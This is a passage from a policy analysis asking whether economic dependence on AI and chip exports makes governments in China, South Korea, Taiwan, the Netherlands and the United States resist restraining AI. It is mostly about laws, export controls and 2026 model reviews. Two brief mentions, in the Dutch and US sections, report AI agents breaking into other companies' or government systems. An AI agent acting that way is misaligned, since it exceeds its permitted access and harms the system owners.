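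China's crackdown on internet companies is limited evidence about AI for two reasons. First, the government continued to promote chips and AI while it restricted shopping, lending and games, so it was partly moving talent and capital towards the industries it wanted to succeed. Second, the leadership was willing to bear a very large loss, but not indefinitely. When the economy slowed in 2022, officials promised to support internet companies, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping received Jack Ma and other founders at a televised meeting.

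Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the internet regulator before offering its public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Generated content must uphold "core socialist values", and since September 2025 companies have had to label it as AI-made. In effect, China requires testing before release, which American federal law did not in 2023. However, the tests mostly cover forbidden content, and these rules do not limit how capable a model may be.

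The government also softened the rules before they took effect. The April 2023 draft required generated content to be true and accurate, while the final text asks companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy. It also exempts research and products that companies don't offer to the public. Chinese developers were trying to catch up with ChatGPT at the time, and the change looks much like what Mistral wanted in Europe.

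The Chinese state both invests in the AI industry and regulates it. Among Chinese AI firms that had both government and private venture capital, 71% received the government money first, according to a study cited by the Congressional Research Service. Such investments often give the state a say in company decisions, which it could use to quietly stop a dangerous project or to speed one up.

In November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). If the standards cover how companies train models and use them internally, they will go well beyond the current rules on AI services offered to the public. The announcement doesn't show how far the government would let its developers fall behind American ones.

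### When states restrain their champions

Foreign regulators mattered most in Volkswagen's case and put pressure on the FAA in Boeing's. They can also change how a home government behaves, because it may prefer to punish its own company rather than leave this to foreigners. *The Rise of Global FCPA Settlements* describes several countries that changed their criminal laws to take part in American foreign-bribery cases because they feared losing authority over their national champions to Washington.

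Foreign penalties can restrain a company only if it needs the foreign market. The EU can fine an American developer that sells a model in Europe, but it has much less power over a model that the developer uses only internally, for example to do AI research. Foreign penalties are also easy to dismiss as protectionism, and the gap between American fines for foreign and domestic companies makes that complaint plausible even if prosecutors are fair.

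A visible disaster does not reliably prompt regulators to act. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash killed 189 people, the plane kept flying. Regulators grounded it only after a second crash that looked the same, and flight data helped establish the cause. Accidents involving AI may be harder to compare, particularly if developers control the records.

In China the trigger was a perceived threat to the rulers' own power. Advanced AI could create such a threat in any country if a company becomes too powerful or officials come to fear losing control of the systems. This might be the strongest motive for restraint, since it doesn't require a government to care about harm to anyone else. But a government that fears a company's power may take over its technology instead of limiting it, and the technology would remain dangerous.

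None of these conditions explains why the AI Act's rules on models survived in 2023. There had been no disaster, and no foreign regulator was forcing Europe to act. The companies most affected were American, so the rules did little harm to most member states. The Council's voting rules also mattered. France, Germany and Italy have about 47% of the EU's population, but blocking a law takes at least four countries, so they needed one more. A government has less power to protect its national champion when countries without champions can outvote it. They can't do that in a national parliament or in treaty talks that require unanimous consent.

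## The record of the chip exporters: Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands

Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands mostly sell hardware for AI models that companies in other countries, above all the United States, build and run. Their main exporters would therefore lose little from domestic rules on models but a great deal from a cap on computing power.

This suggests the hypothesis that dependence on hardware exports leaves a government free to regulate AI models at home but makes it resist anything that reduces demand for chips or the machines that make them. Testing this requires examining both each country's rules on models and its limits on the hardware it sells. It also requires examining the motives for those limits, since most limits on hardware so far have served national security.

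### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, about a year after parliament passed it. Much of the law promotes the industry through state support for research, data centres and start-ups. According to the law firm Cooley, it also requires companies to tell users when a service runs on generative AI, and to label synthetic images, sound and video that people could mistake for real. If a system can seriously affect people's lives or rights, in fields such as healthcare, energy or hiring, its operator must protect users, explain the results and keep a human in charge.

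The third area is the most capable models. *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니* (윤, 2026) says that if a system's training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, it uses the most advanced technology, and it could seriously endanger fundamental rights, its operator must identify, assess and reduce the risks and monitor the system continuously. Training on 10,000 chips that each complete 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 116 days to reach 10²⁶. It would reach 10²⁵, the EU's threshold for its strictest duties on models, in about 12 days.

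*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that when the law took effect, the government believed no model in Korea or abroad met the conditions. Outside estimates already put at least one American model, xAI's Grok 4, above 10²⁶. Unless the government disputed those estimates, it was relying on the two vaguer conditions, which leave it a lot of discretion.

South Korea's science ministry can order a company to correct a violation and can suspend a service that threatens safety. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, with no criminal penalties. Samsung made an operating profit of 146.7 trillion won in the first half of 2026, or roughly 30 million won every three seconds. A suspension would cost a big AI company far more than the fine, but a company that ignored the order would be fined at most 30 million won. The law therefore relies on companies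 wanting to avoid an open fight with the ministry, as most probably do.

For at least the first year, the ministry is not imposing fines or opening investigations, except in serious cases such as deaths or human-rights violations, according to the US government's trade guide *South Korea AI Basic Act*. This grace period could end as early as 22 January 2027, but officials said from the start that they might extend it, depending on international standards and market conditions. They do not appear to have announced an extension by early December 2026.

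They do have a practical reason to want one. The ministry is rewriting its guidelines on which systems count as high-impact, and 서울신문's *[단독] “AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026) reports that the ministry aims to finish in January but may take until mid-2027. Fines could then start before companies know whether the duties apply to them. Many are already unsure. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that the law's help desk had received 461 online enquiries by September, 212 of them about the transparency duties.

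### A world first or an empty shell?

The EU's safety duties for frontier models, the most capable models of their time, took effect in August 2025, five months before Korea's, and their computing-power threshold is a tenth of Korea's. Korean officials describe their country's duties as the first of their kind in any law, but Korea can say only that it was the first single country to have them.

The privacy lawyer Min takes the opposite view in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, which discusses the draft enforcement decree of September 2025. He argues that the government neutralised the law by delaying its consequences and narrowing its scope. The ministry wrote in its own documents that the grace period would have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". It could have added high-risk uses in the decree but chose not to, and it exempted companies from separate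 measures if the developer of the AI they use had already met its obligations. Min expects real oversight to come from Korea's privacy law, which has a strong enforcement agency.

Min's view fits the law's first year better than the officials' view does. The rule applied to no model when it took effect, and nobody is collecting the $20,000 fine, so it restrains very little. But the law could get stricter without any amendment, since a fixed threshold covers more models as companies use more computing power. It also gives the ministry powers of inspection and suspension that a later government could use.

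South Korean politicians and companies now want different changes to the AI Basic Act. Members of parliament proposed nine amendments between late June and early August 2026 (안 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety, and others would relax the labelling duties. In October the country's main business federation asked for 19 changes. It complained, among other things, that AI for a company's internal use faces the same rules as services for customers (박 2026, *사내용 AI까지 규제?*).

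The government's position is closer to the companies'. In November the National AI Strategy Committee adopted a framework for future AI legislation (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Under the framework, rules for companies should clarify existing standards rather than add duties. But the committee promised to legislate quickly against misuse that endangers people's lives or basic rights and that existing laws can't deal with. It also set up a task force on superintelligence, which has until June 2027 to find ten improvements to the national AI plan.

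Chip income is a poor explanation for the weakness of South Korea's AI law. Parliament passed the law in December 2024, when chips made up about a fifth of exports, before their share rose to half. Samsung and SK hynix also had little reason to fight it, because a safety rule for models costs their memory businesses almost nothing.

Korea's wish to catch up in AI models explains the weakness better. The ministry's head of AI policy, Eom Yeol, said in November that this was the last "golden time" to catch up with the United States and China. The best Korean model had scored 47 on an independent index, against 63 for the best American model and 60 for the best Chinese one, according to 안 (2026), in *[K-AI 이노베이터] 엄열 과기정통부 실장 "AI 선도국 따라잡을 마지막 골든타임*. Korea would have this motive even if it sold no memory chips, and the same motive led France to protect Mistral in 2023.

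### What Korea plans to do with the windfall

Korea is collecting more tax than it forecast, and it could save the extra revenue in case a later limit on AI reduces its income. *Semiconductor boom puts Korea on track for record high tax revenue* (Jun, 2026) reports that the country first forecast 390 trillion won in national tax revenue for 2026, raised this to 415.4 trillion in April, and by August expected close to 450 trillion. Analysts at KB Securities estimated that Samsung and SK hynix alone could pay 50 trillion won or more in interim corporate tax. Two years earlier, revenue had fallen 30.8 trillion won short of forecast.

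The budget minister, Park Hong-keun, wants to put as much of the extra money as possible into a Future Response Fund, which would invest in future industries and policies for young people. How well the fund could make up for lost tax revenue will depend on what it buys. Suppose it holds 100 trillion won when an international limit on AI cuts tax revenue by 25 trillion a year. If the money is in foreign bonds, the fund can cover the loss for four years. If it is in Korean chip and AI companies whose shares halve in value because of the limit, the state also loses 50 trillion won as an investor, and the fund can cover the lost revenue for only two years.

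Saving Korea's chip windfall is better than spending it all at once, but a fund for future industries could easily end up investing in the industry whose decline it is supposed to insure against, which would leave Korea more dependent on AI. Norway's oil fund avoids this problem by investing abroad. Spending on young people raises a different problem, because families would come to count on the new benefits and the government would need the chip money to continue.

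### Limits on Korean chips

South Korea has long controlled the export of know-how. A company must get the government's approval, or at least notify it, before transferring "national core technology" abroad, which includes advanced methods of making memory chips. The rule shields Korean companies from foreign competitors but leaves them free to sell the finished chips, so it protects the country's chip income instead of reducing it.

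The United States imposed the main limits on sales of finished chips. In December 2024 it restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, including memory that Korean companies make in South Korea. It later withdrew the standing permission that let Samsung and SK hynix bring American equipment into their factories in China, and after talks with the South Korean government replaced it with yearly approvals. South Korea accepted these rules but negotiated for exceptions, as one would expect of a state that depends on both the chip trade and American protection.

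### Taiwan

Taiwan's legislature passed its own AI Basic Act on 23 December 2025, and the law took effect on 14 January 2026. It has only 20 clauses, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Taiwan’s AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia*. Almost all its duties fall on the government. *The Artificial Intelligence Basic Act is promulgated and enters into force*, by the lawyers Tseng and Cheng, explains that officials must follow seven principles, including safety, transparency and accountability, and provide budgets, subsidies and tax incentives for AI.

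The law contains no penalties for companies, but it provides for rules that could bind them later, including warnings on high-risk products and arrangements for liability, compensation or insurance. Officials must first decide what counts as high-risk. The digital ministry's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*, says the ministry will develop a classification of AI risks and methods for testing AI systems. A deputy head of Taiwan's science council said in September 2026 that the government would take two years to set up risk management.

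Taiwan has few developers of large models to protect, and a strict law on models would have cost its chipmakers nothing. If dependence on hardware leaves a state free to regulate models, Taiwan has hardly used that freedom so far.

Taiwan's limits on hardware are firmer. In June 2025 the government added 601 organisations to its list of restricted buyers, including the Chinese companies Huawei, which designs AI processors, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Taiwanese companies now need a licence to sell them controlled high-tech goods. The government cited national security and the spread of weapons as its reasons.

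Listing Huawei and SMIC probably cost Taiwan very little in lost sales. TSMC had stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020 because American rules forbade it, so most of the lawful trade in advanced chips had ended years before. SMIC competes with TSMC and was never an important customer. In 2024, however, researchers found silicon from TSMC in a Huawei AI processor, apparently supplied through another Chinese company. The listing gave Taiwan its own legal basis for stopping such sales.

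Another Taiwanese rule keeps the newest chip processes on the island. For years officials let TSMC use a process abroad only if it was at least one generation behind the newest one in Taiwan, and in late 2025 they spoke of a two-generation gap. A 2025 amendment to the Industrial Innovation Act strengthened their power to block Taiwanese companies' investments abroad on security grounds. Many Taiwanese think other countries will help defend the island as long as they need its chips, and the rule also keeps engineering jobs at home.

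Neither the listing nor the process rule is meant for AI safety. The listing makes it harder for one country to build powerful models, while the process rule only governs where TSMC makes its chips. The process rule could still make a later safety limit easier to enforce, because inspectors would have fewer factories to count chips at if the newest processors all came from Taiwan than if production were spread over three continents. But Taiwan might not let its factories be used this way, because its safety depends partly on the world wanting as many of its chips as possible.

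### Dutch controls on ASML since 2019

The Dutch controls began with a single extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine, which SMIC had ordered from ASML in 2018. The Dutch government initially granted an export licence. American officials lobbied against the sale and raised it during Prime Minister Mark Rutte's visit to the White House in July 2019. The licence expired that summer, and the government did not renew it.

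ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, which the US congressional Select Committee on China regards as a great success of American diplomacy. In the committee's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar attributes this to the first Trump administration's pressure on the Netherlands. One EUV machine was worth roughly $150 million, or a little over 1% of ASML's sales in 2019.

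The next controls covered deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that can still make fairly advanced chips. After talks with the United States and Japan, the Netherlands required export licences for the more advanced DUV machines from September 2023. A month later the United States claimed authority over exports of two slightly older models. The Dutch government brought these under its own licensing in September 2024 so that it, rather than the United States, would decide on ASML's applications. In April 2025 it extended the licence requirement to some measuring and inspection equipment.

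The rules did ASML little harm at first. Chinese chipmakers hurried to take delivery, and China accounted for 46% of ASML's sales of new machines in the third quarter of 2023. The chipmakers could also keep buying models the rules did not cover. In April 2026, Moolenaar complained that ASML was about to ship one of these, the NXT:1965i, through what he considered a loophole.

The Netherlands has repeatedly given up sales of its most important technology. This seems to be only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the Dutch acted under pressure from their main ally, for security reasons and at a modest cost. None of the measures reduced world demand for lithography machines.

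### The Dutch campaign against the MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, which members of both American parties introduced in April 2026, would cost far more. It would ban the sale of all immersion DUV machines to China and restrict the servicing of machines already there (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

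Servicing may matter more than new sales. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but without ASML's maintenance their output would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full ban on servicing could cut its revenue by 14 to 15%. That is about €4.7 billion of its €32.7 billion in 2025 sales, or 0.4% of Dutch GDP. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk from the entire MATCH Act at up to $9 billion.

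The Dutch government has fought the bill unusually hard. In June the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, met the commerce secretary and members of Congress in Washington, and said it was "exceptional" for him to take such concerns to Congress, according to The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs*. In November the foreign ministry called the bill's reach over other countries "unacceptable between partners". In early December the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress, and the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the proposal "extremely unwise" alongside President Macron in Paris, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

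The bill had not become law by 8 December 2026. Its supporters had tied it to the annual defence bill, which Congress wanted to pass before the end of the year. But Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said it was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Sjoerdsma was due back in Washington on 9 and 10 December to argue against it.

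The Dutch government says it objects mainly to coercion. Sjoerdsma shares the American concern about military use of the technology but wants the Netherlands to make its own decision on each licence. This is consistent with the government taking over licensing for two DUV models in 2024.

Sovereignty can't be the whole explanation, though. If the Netherlands objected only to American compulsion, it could adopt the same limits in its own law, and Washington would have nothing to impose. It has not offered to. It might fear that giving in once would invite more demands, but ministers have also spoken openly about the money. Sjoerdsma said in June that "the stakes for the Netherlands may be very high".

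Dassen adds that limiting sales would make Chinese companies develop their own machines faster. This may well be true, but China was already trying hard to develop them, and its lithography industry still met only about 1% of the country's needs. The argument also serves the interests of Dassen's company, which wants to keep selling.

### What the three governments have said about slowing AI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing the development of frontier models so that safety measures could catch up. Research would continue under his proposal, but outside experts would check models each time AI reached a certain level of ability. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed that some slowing was a good idea, and governments had to react.

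South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, rejected the idea four days later. "We have no room to slow AI down now," he wrote in a post (안, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'*). He argued that slowing down is a very different matter for a country trying to catch up than for one in the lead. The post, which did not mention memory sales, also said that AI needed brakes that work and that safety measures should speed up along with the technology.

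Two weeks later the National AI Strategy Committee held a seminar on the proposal (서, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"...'속도조절'은 후순위*). Kim Sung-hoon, who runs the Korean developer Upstage, wanted Korea to first acquire AI that can improve itself, and only then consider slowing down along with everyone else. Several speakers feared that Korea would fall behind if it slowed down alone. The committee's vice-chairman, Ha Jung-woo, came closer to the hardware argument when he said Korea needed safe frontier AI both to join the top three AI powers and to secure an irreplaceable place in the global supply chain.

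Taiwan's answer was much more about hardware. On 17 September a cabinet spokeswoman said that AI development remained an important global trend and that the government would maintain Taiwan's key role in the supply chain. She quoted the premier's slogan that computing power is national power. The economics ministry added that customer demand was still strong (謝, 2026, *AI「降速」聲浪！政院：AI發展與應用仍是全球重要趨勢*). Officials seem to have treated a safety proposal partly as news about hardware orders. But they did not say they opposed it, and they may have been trying to calm investors.

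The Dutch government has been less explicit about a slowdown, although members of parliament have pressed it on the dangers. In September a senator asked which authorities could stop an AI system that became dangerous through its own behaviour (Nicolaï, 2026, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). He noted that in December 2024 the Dutch security services had put the chance of such a threat to national security at "very small", and asked whether they had changed their minds after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in 2026. In October the digital economy minister replied to a member of the lower house who had cited an Anthropic employee's warning that AI might wipe out humanity (Aerdts, 2026, *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico’s*).

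In November Aerdts published the cabinet's general plan for AI, which aims to use the benefits of AI, limit reliance on foreign powers and strengthen national security (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China*). The government sent parliament a letter the same day responding to two reports with the shared message that the Netherlands and Europe must act now to keep control of their future (1848.nl, 2026, *Reactie op het AI Deltaplan en het rapport Europe2031*).

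None of the three governments appears to have taken a public position on an international cap on computing power. South Korea and the Netherlands both signed the declaration of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 and joined the ministerial statement at the Seoul summit in 2024, but neither document was binding or limited hardware. Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, and most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it might find it hard to join a treaty that imposed a cap.

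### How well the hypothesis holds up

| Country | Measure | Main purpose | Hardware sales at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, 2026 | promoting AI, with some safety duties | almost none |
| South Korea | Approval for exports of core technology | protecting know-how | few, since finished chips are exempt |
| Taiwan | AI Basic Act, 2026 | promoting AI, with safety principles | none |
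| Taiwan | Listing of Huawei and SMIC, 2025 | national security | small, after earlier American rules |
| Taiwan | Newest processes stay on the island | national security and jobs | few, since it mostly affects where factories stand |
| Netherlands | EU AI Act | safety and rights | almost none |
| Netherlands | No EUV licence for China, 2019 | national security | a little over 1% of ASML's sales |
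| Netherlands | DUV licences, 2023–25 | national security | modest at first |
| Netherlands | MATCH Act (American bill, which the Dutch oppose) | American national security | 14–15% of ASML's revenue from a full servicing ban |

The record weakly supports the first half of the hypothesis. All three countries have laws on AI models, so chip exports did not prevent them. But the strictest of these laws is the EU's, which applies in all 27 member states. The Netherlands would have it even without ASML, so it is little evidence of Dutch willingness to restrain AI.

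Japan's economy depends much less on AI hardware than Taiwan's or South Korea's, yet its 2025 AI law also promotes the technology and carries no penalties. All three countries could have passed their laws because they generally prefer light regulation or want to catch up with the United States and China, rather than because of their chip industries.

The hypothesis also assumes that hardware companies don't care about rules for models, which is becoming less true. ASML signed the companies' letter asking for a two-year pause in parts of the EU's AI Act, and a few months later, in 2025, it invested €1.3 billion in Mistral and became its largest shareholder. In Korea, SK hynix belongs to the same business group as SK Telecom, which develops large language models. A strict law on models would therefore cost some hardware companies more than it used to, though still very little compared with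 their income from chips and machines.

The best evidence for the second half of the hypothesis is that the Netherlands cooperated on the earlier controls, which cost ASML little, but resisted the MATCH Act, which could cost the company a seventh of its revenue. Taiwan's listing of Huawei and SMIC fits this pattern. But the MATCH Act also overrides Dutch decisions more openly than the earlier measures did, so it is hard to tell how much of the Dutch resistance is due to the cost and how much to the coercion.

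A worldwide safety cap on computing power would reduce orders from all of ASML's customers, whereas the MATCH Act would take away one group while others were waiting for machines. Korean chip exports equal roughly a quarter of the country's GDP, so a cap that cut them by a fifth would cost up to 5% of GDP, about twelve times the share that the servicing ban would cost the Dutch. South Korea would probably resist such a cap even more strongly, unless its government was convinced that the cap would prevent a disaster.

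American pressure explains the hardware controls better than economic dependence does. The United States pressed the Dutch before their decisions of 2019 and 2023, and American rules stopped TSMC's sales to Huawei long before Taiwanese rules did. The allies' position on an AI slowdown may also depend on Washington. President Trump called the September proposal a conspiracy that helps China, and European governments said halting AI was not an option (Hsiao 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). A country that relies on the United States for its defence has a reason not to contradict Trump, even if it sells no chips.

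South Korea and the Netherlands have joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for cooperation on AI and chip supply chains, and Taiwan supports it. The group exists to secure supplies, not to limit them. But if Washington ever wanted to cap computing power, the group would already bring together many of the countries it needed, and they have accepted costly American requests before.

The threat from China matters most in Taiwan. A government that believes chips protect the island from invasion would oppose a fall in demand for them even if the industry paid no tax. Economic dependence and fear of China would therefore both lead Taiwan to act the same way, and nothing it has done so far distinguishes their effects. In the Netherlands the two motives conflict, because sales to China bring in money but concern about its military is a reason to limit them.

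Three countries are too few to settle how economic dependence on AI affects a state's willingness to restrain it, particularly as each country's record has its own rival explanation. The period is also very short. Most of the laws and controls date from before the boom of 2026, so governments chose them when they depended less on AI than they do now. Officials' remarks at press conferences or on social media are weaker evidence than votes, and none of the three countries has yet had to vote on a limit that would reduce world demand for chips.

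South Korea will decide in early 2027 whether to extend its grace period, at a time when chips make up half of its exports. The decision would still be a poor test of the hypothesis, because fining an AI developer would not reduce Samsung's memory orders. If the government extends the period, the most likely reason is that it wants to protect Korean models. A better test would be an international proposal to limit the size of data centres, which South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands would each have to accept or reject.

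## The record of the United States and California

In May 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down in March as President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". As evidence, he said AI had provided 75% of economic growth in the first quarter. He had made the same argument in office. At a meeting with lawmakers and technology leaders, he attacked attempts to slow AI for "all the damage that would do to our economic growth" (Bove, 2026, *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*).

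The 75% matches official figures on business investment. Spending on information-processing equipment, software, and research and development contributed 1.52 percentage points to growth of 2%, or 76%. But these categories include payroll software and drug research, and the calculation doesn't subtract imported servers. Consumer spending contributed another 1.08 points, or 54% by the same method. The two shares add up to 130% because imports and other items pulled the total down. Neither share therefore measures how much growth would disappear if the spending stopped.

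Sacks's figure also doesn't fully support his conclusion. If AI had provided 1.5 percentage points of the 2% growth, the economy would still have grown by 0.5% without it. With growth that low, a crash in share prices could have caused a recession, so the danger is real, but only a very broad limit on AI would cancel most of the investment. A requirement to test models before release would not stop construction of the data centres.

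Sacks added that "polls may show that AI is not popular, but economic growth is." If he is right, restraining AI will lose a politician more votes through slower growth than it gains from people who fear the technology.

### The dispute over state AI laws

The Trump administration has made a milder version of the argument in the federal campaign against state AI laws. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told agencies to consider a state's AI rules before giving the state AI funding. In November 2025, Trump posted that AI investment was helping to make the American economy the "HOTTEST" in the world and that overregulation by the states threatened this "Major Growth Engine" (Bussey, 2025, *Trump calls for federal AI standards, end to state 'patchwork' regulations*).

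The Senate had already voted 99 to 1, in July 2025, to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. The administration had backed the ban, and states that broke it would have lost federal money.

In December 2025 Trump signed an order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. The order also required the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by March 2026. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* predicts that Colorado and California will be the most likely targets. The order credits the administration's light regulation with trillions of dollars of investment. At the signing, Trump called AI the biggest industry anybody has seen, and Sacks complained of more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures, according to a transcript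 from Rev.

A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the White House also went back to Congress. On 20 March 2026 it published four pages of legislative recommendations, which *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II* (treeofwoe, 2026) describes as an attempt to make its AI policy permanent. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026).

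The same draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports. The dispute was still unresolved at the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override state laws since December 2025.

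The administration's main complaint was the patchwork of fifty different rules. A strict national law would solve that problem as well as a weak one, but the December order called for a national standard with as little burden as possible. Officials therefore seem to have objected to the cost of the rules as well as their variety. They also constantly cited competition with China, which would be a reason to avoid costly rules even if AI added nothing to this year's growth. Trump usually makes the two arguments together in his speeches, and it is hard to say which matters more to him.

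State governments care about growth too. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed the reports of 18 state AI committees and found that they consistently gave more attention to AI's benefits than to its risks. Even so, the number of state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024. Most of those laws deal with particular uses of AI and would cost model developers little.

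### The federal restraints of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The government began to consider some kind of review before release. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier* reports that Trump declined to sign a first draft of an order because he found it too regulatory, then on 2 June signed one that was almost the same, with the review period cut from 90 days to 30. Lobbyists for the big technology companies had expected a tougher order (Ehsan, 2026, in *Trump Just Signed a Scaled-Back AI Executive Order*, calls the result considerably softer).

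Under the order, companies can voluntarily give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before they release it (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, which Just Security argues the president could not have imposed without a law from Congress. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights nevertheless sees the beginnings of a mandatory system in the order, because the government is to build a benchmark for recognising when a model has become dangerous.

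Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both from all users, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. Both models were available again on 1 July.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and gave officials the partners' names. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes these events in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and concludes that a voluntary programme had become an involuntary one. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank much friendlier to the industry, reaches the same conclusion.

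The government finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models it covers and who may read it. Until the government publishes the rules, companies can't know in advance what would get a model stopped, and the public can't know whether the reviews are strict.

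### Security, safety or control over firms

National security explains most of what happened in June. The order is about cyberattacks, the models were good at hacking, and the legal tool was an export control. The government did not give loss of control over AI as a reason. A review for hacking ability could still catch a model that is dangerous in other ways, so the programme has some value for safety even if officials did not design it for that.

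The administration may also have wanted to discipline Anthropic. The Defense Department had been fighting the company since February over the terms for military use of its models, and had tried to label it a supply-chain risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June action arbitrary, but notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The legal basis for the action was weak. According to Harvard Law Review, the government could hardly argue that foreigners had received controlled technology when they only had potential access to answers the model had not yet written. No control category covered the models themselves, because the administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created one.

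But a feud with Anthropic can't explain the limit on GPT-5.6, since OpenAI was on much better terms with the White House. OpenAI received a request, whereas Anthropic had received a legal prohibition. OpenAI probably found the request easier to accept after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, but it objected to this kind of access process becoming the long-term default.

The system may give the government control over firms even if that was not its purpose. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in May that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions. It could ask for better safeguards, or for a model that flatters the president, and a company would find it hard to refuse either request. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, calling the approval process "opaque, almost vibes-based".

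It is harder to establish how much the economic cost shortened the restrictions. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, and the limited release of GPT-5.6 lasted 12. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models. The government has not published its reasons for lifting the restrictions, and both periods fit within the order's 30-day limit, so officials may just have finished their checks. The cut in the review period from 90 days to 30 is better evidence that commercial concerns weakened the policy, since Trump had rejected the 90-day version as too regulatory.

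The national economy had little at stake in either case. A developer with yearly sales of $60 billion that went 19 days without any sales would lose about $3 billion, or 0.01% of American GDP, and its customers could switch to a competitor's model. The June restrictions show that a government that often cites AI's contribution to growth will stop individual models for security reasons, but they are very weak evidence that it would accept a limit on the whole industry.

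Trump's later remarks suggest it would not. In September, when the heads of the leading developers agreed that AI should slow down, he answered that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. Two weeks later he told TIME (2026) that regulation can put companies out of business, and mentioned the trillions of dollars being invested in the country. In the same interview he threatened to penalize AI companies if their agents broke into government systems, but added that he did not have to destroy the industry.

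### What Washington earns directly

Besides taxes, the federal government now has some income that depends on particular companies. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay it 15% of the revenue from Chinese sales of the H20, a processor it had weakened to comply with export controls. The arrangement was legally awkward because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control law forbids fees for licence applications. Weeks later Nvidia said the government had still not put the deal into a regulation. Chinese authorities were also discouraging companies from buying the chip.

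In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 to China in return for a 25% cut. This time the government used a tariff, which was legally sounder. Since January 2026 the chips have had to enter the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan to China, and the government charges a 25% import duty on them. Nvidia said in late February that it had not yet earned any revenue from these sales. In September Trump cited the government's cut as a success, but it is unclear how much money has come in.

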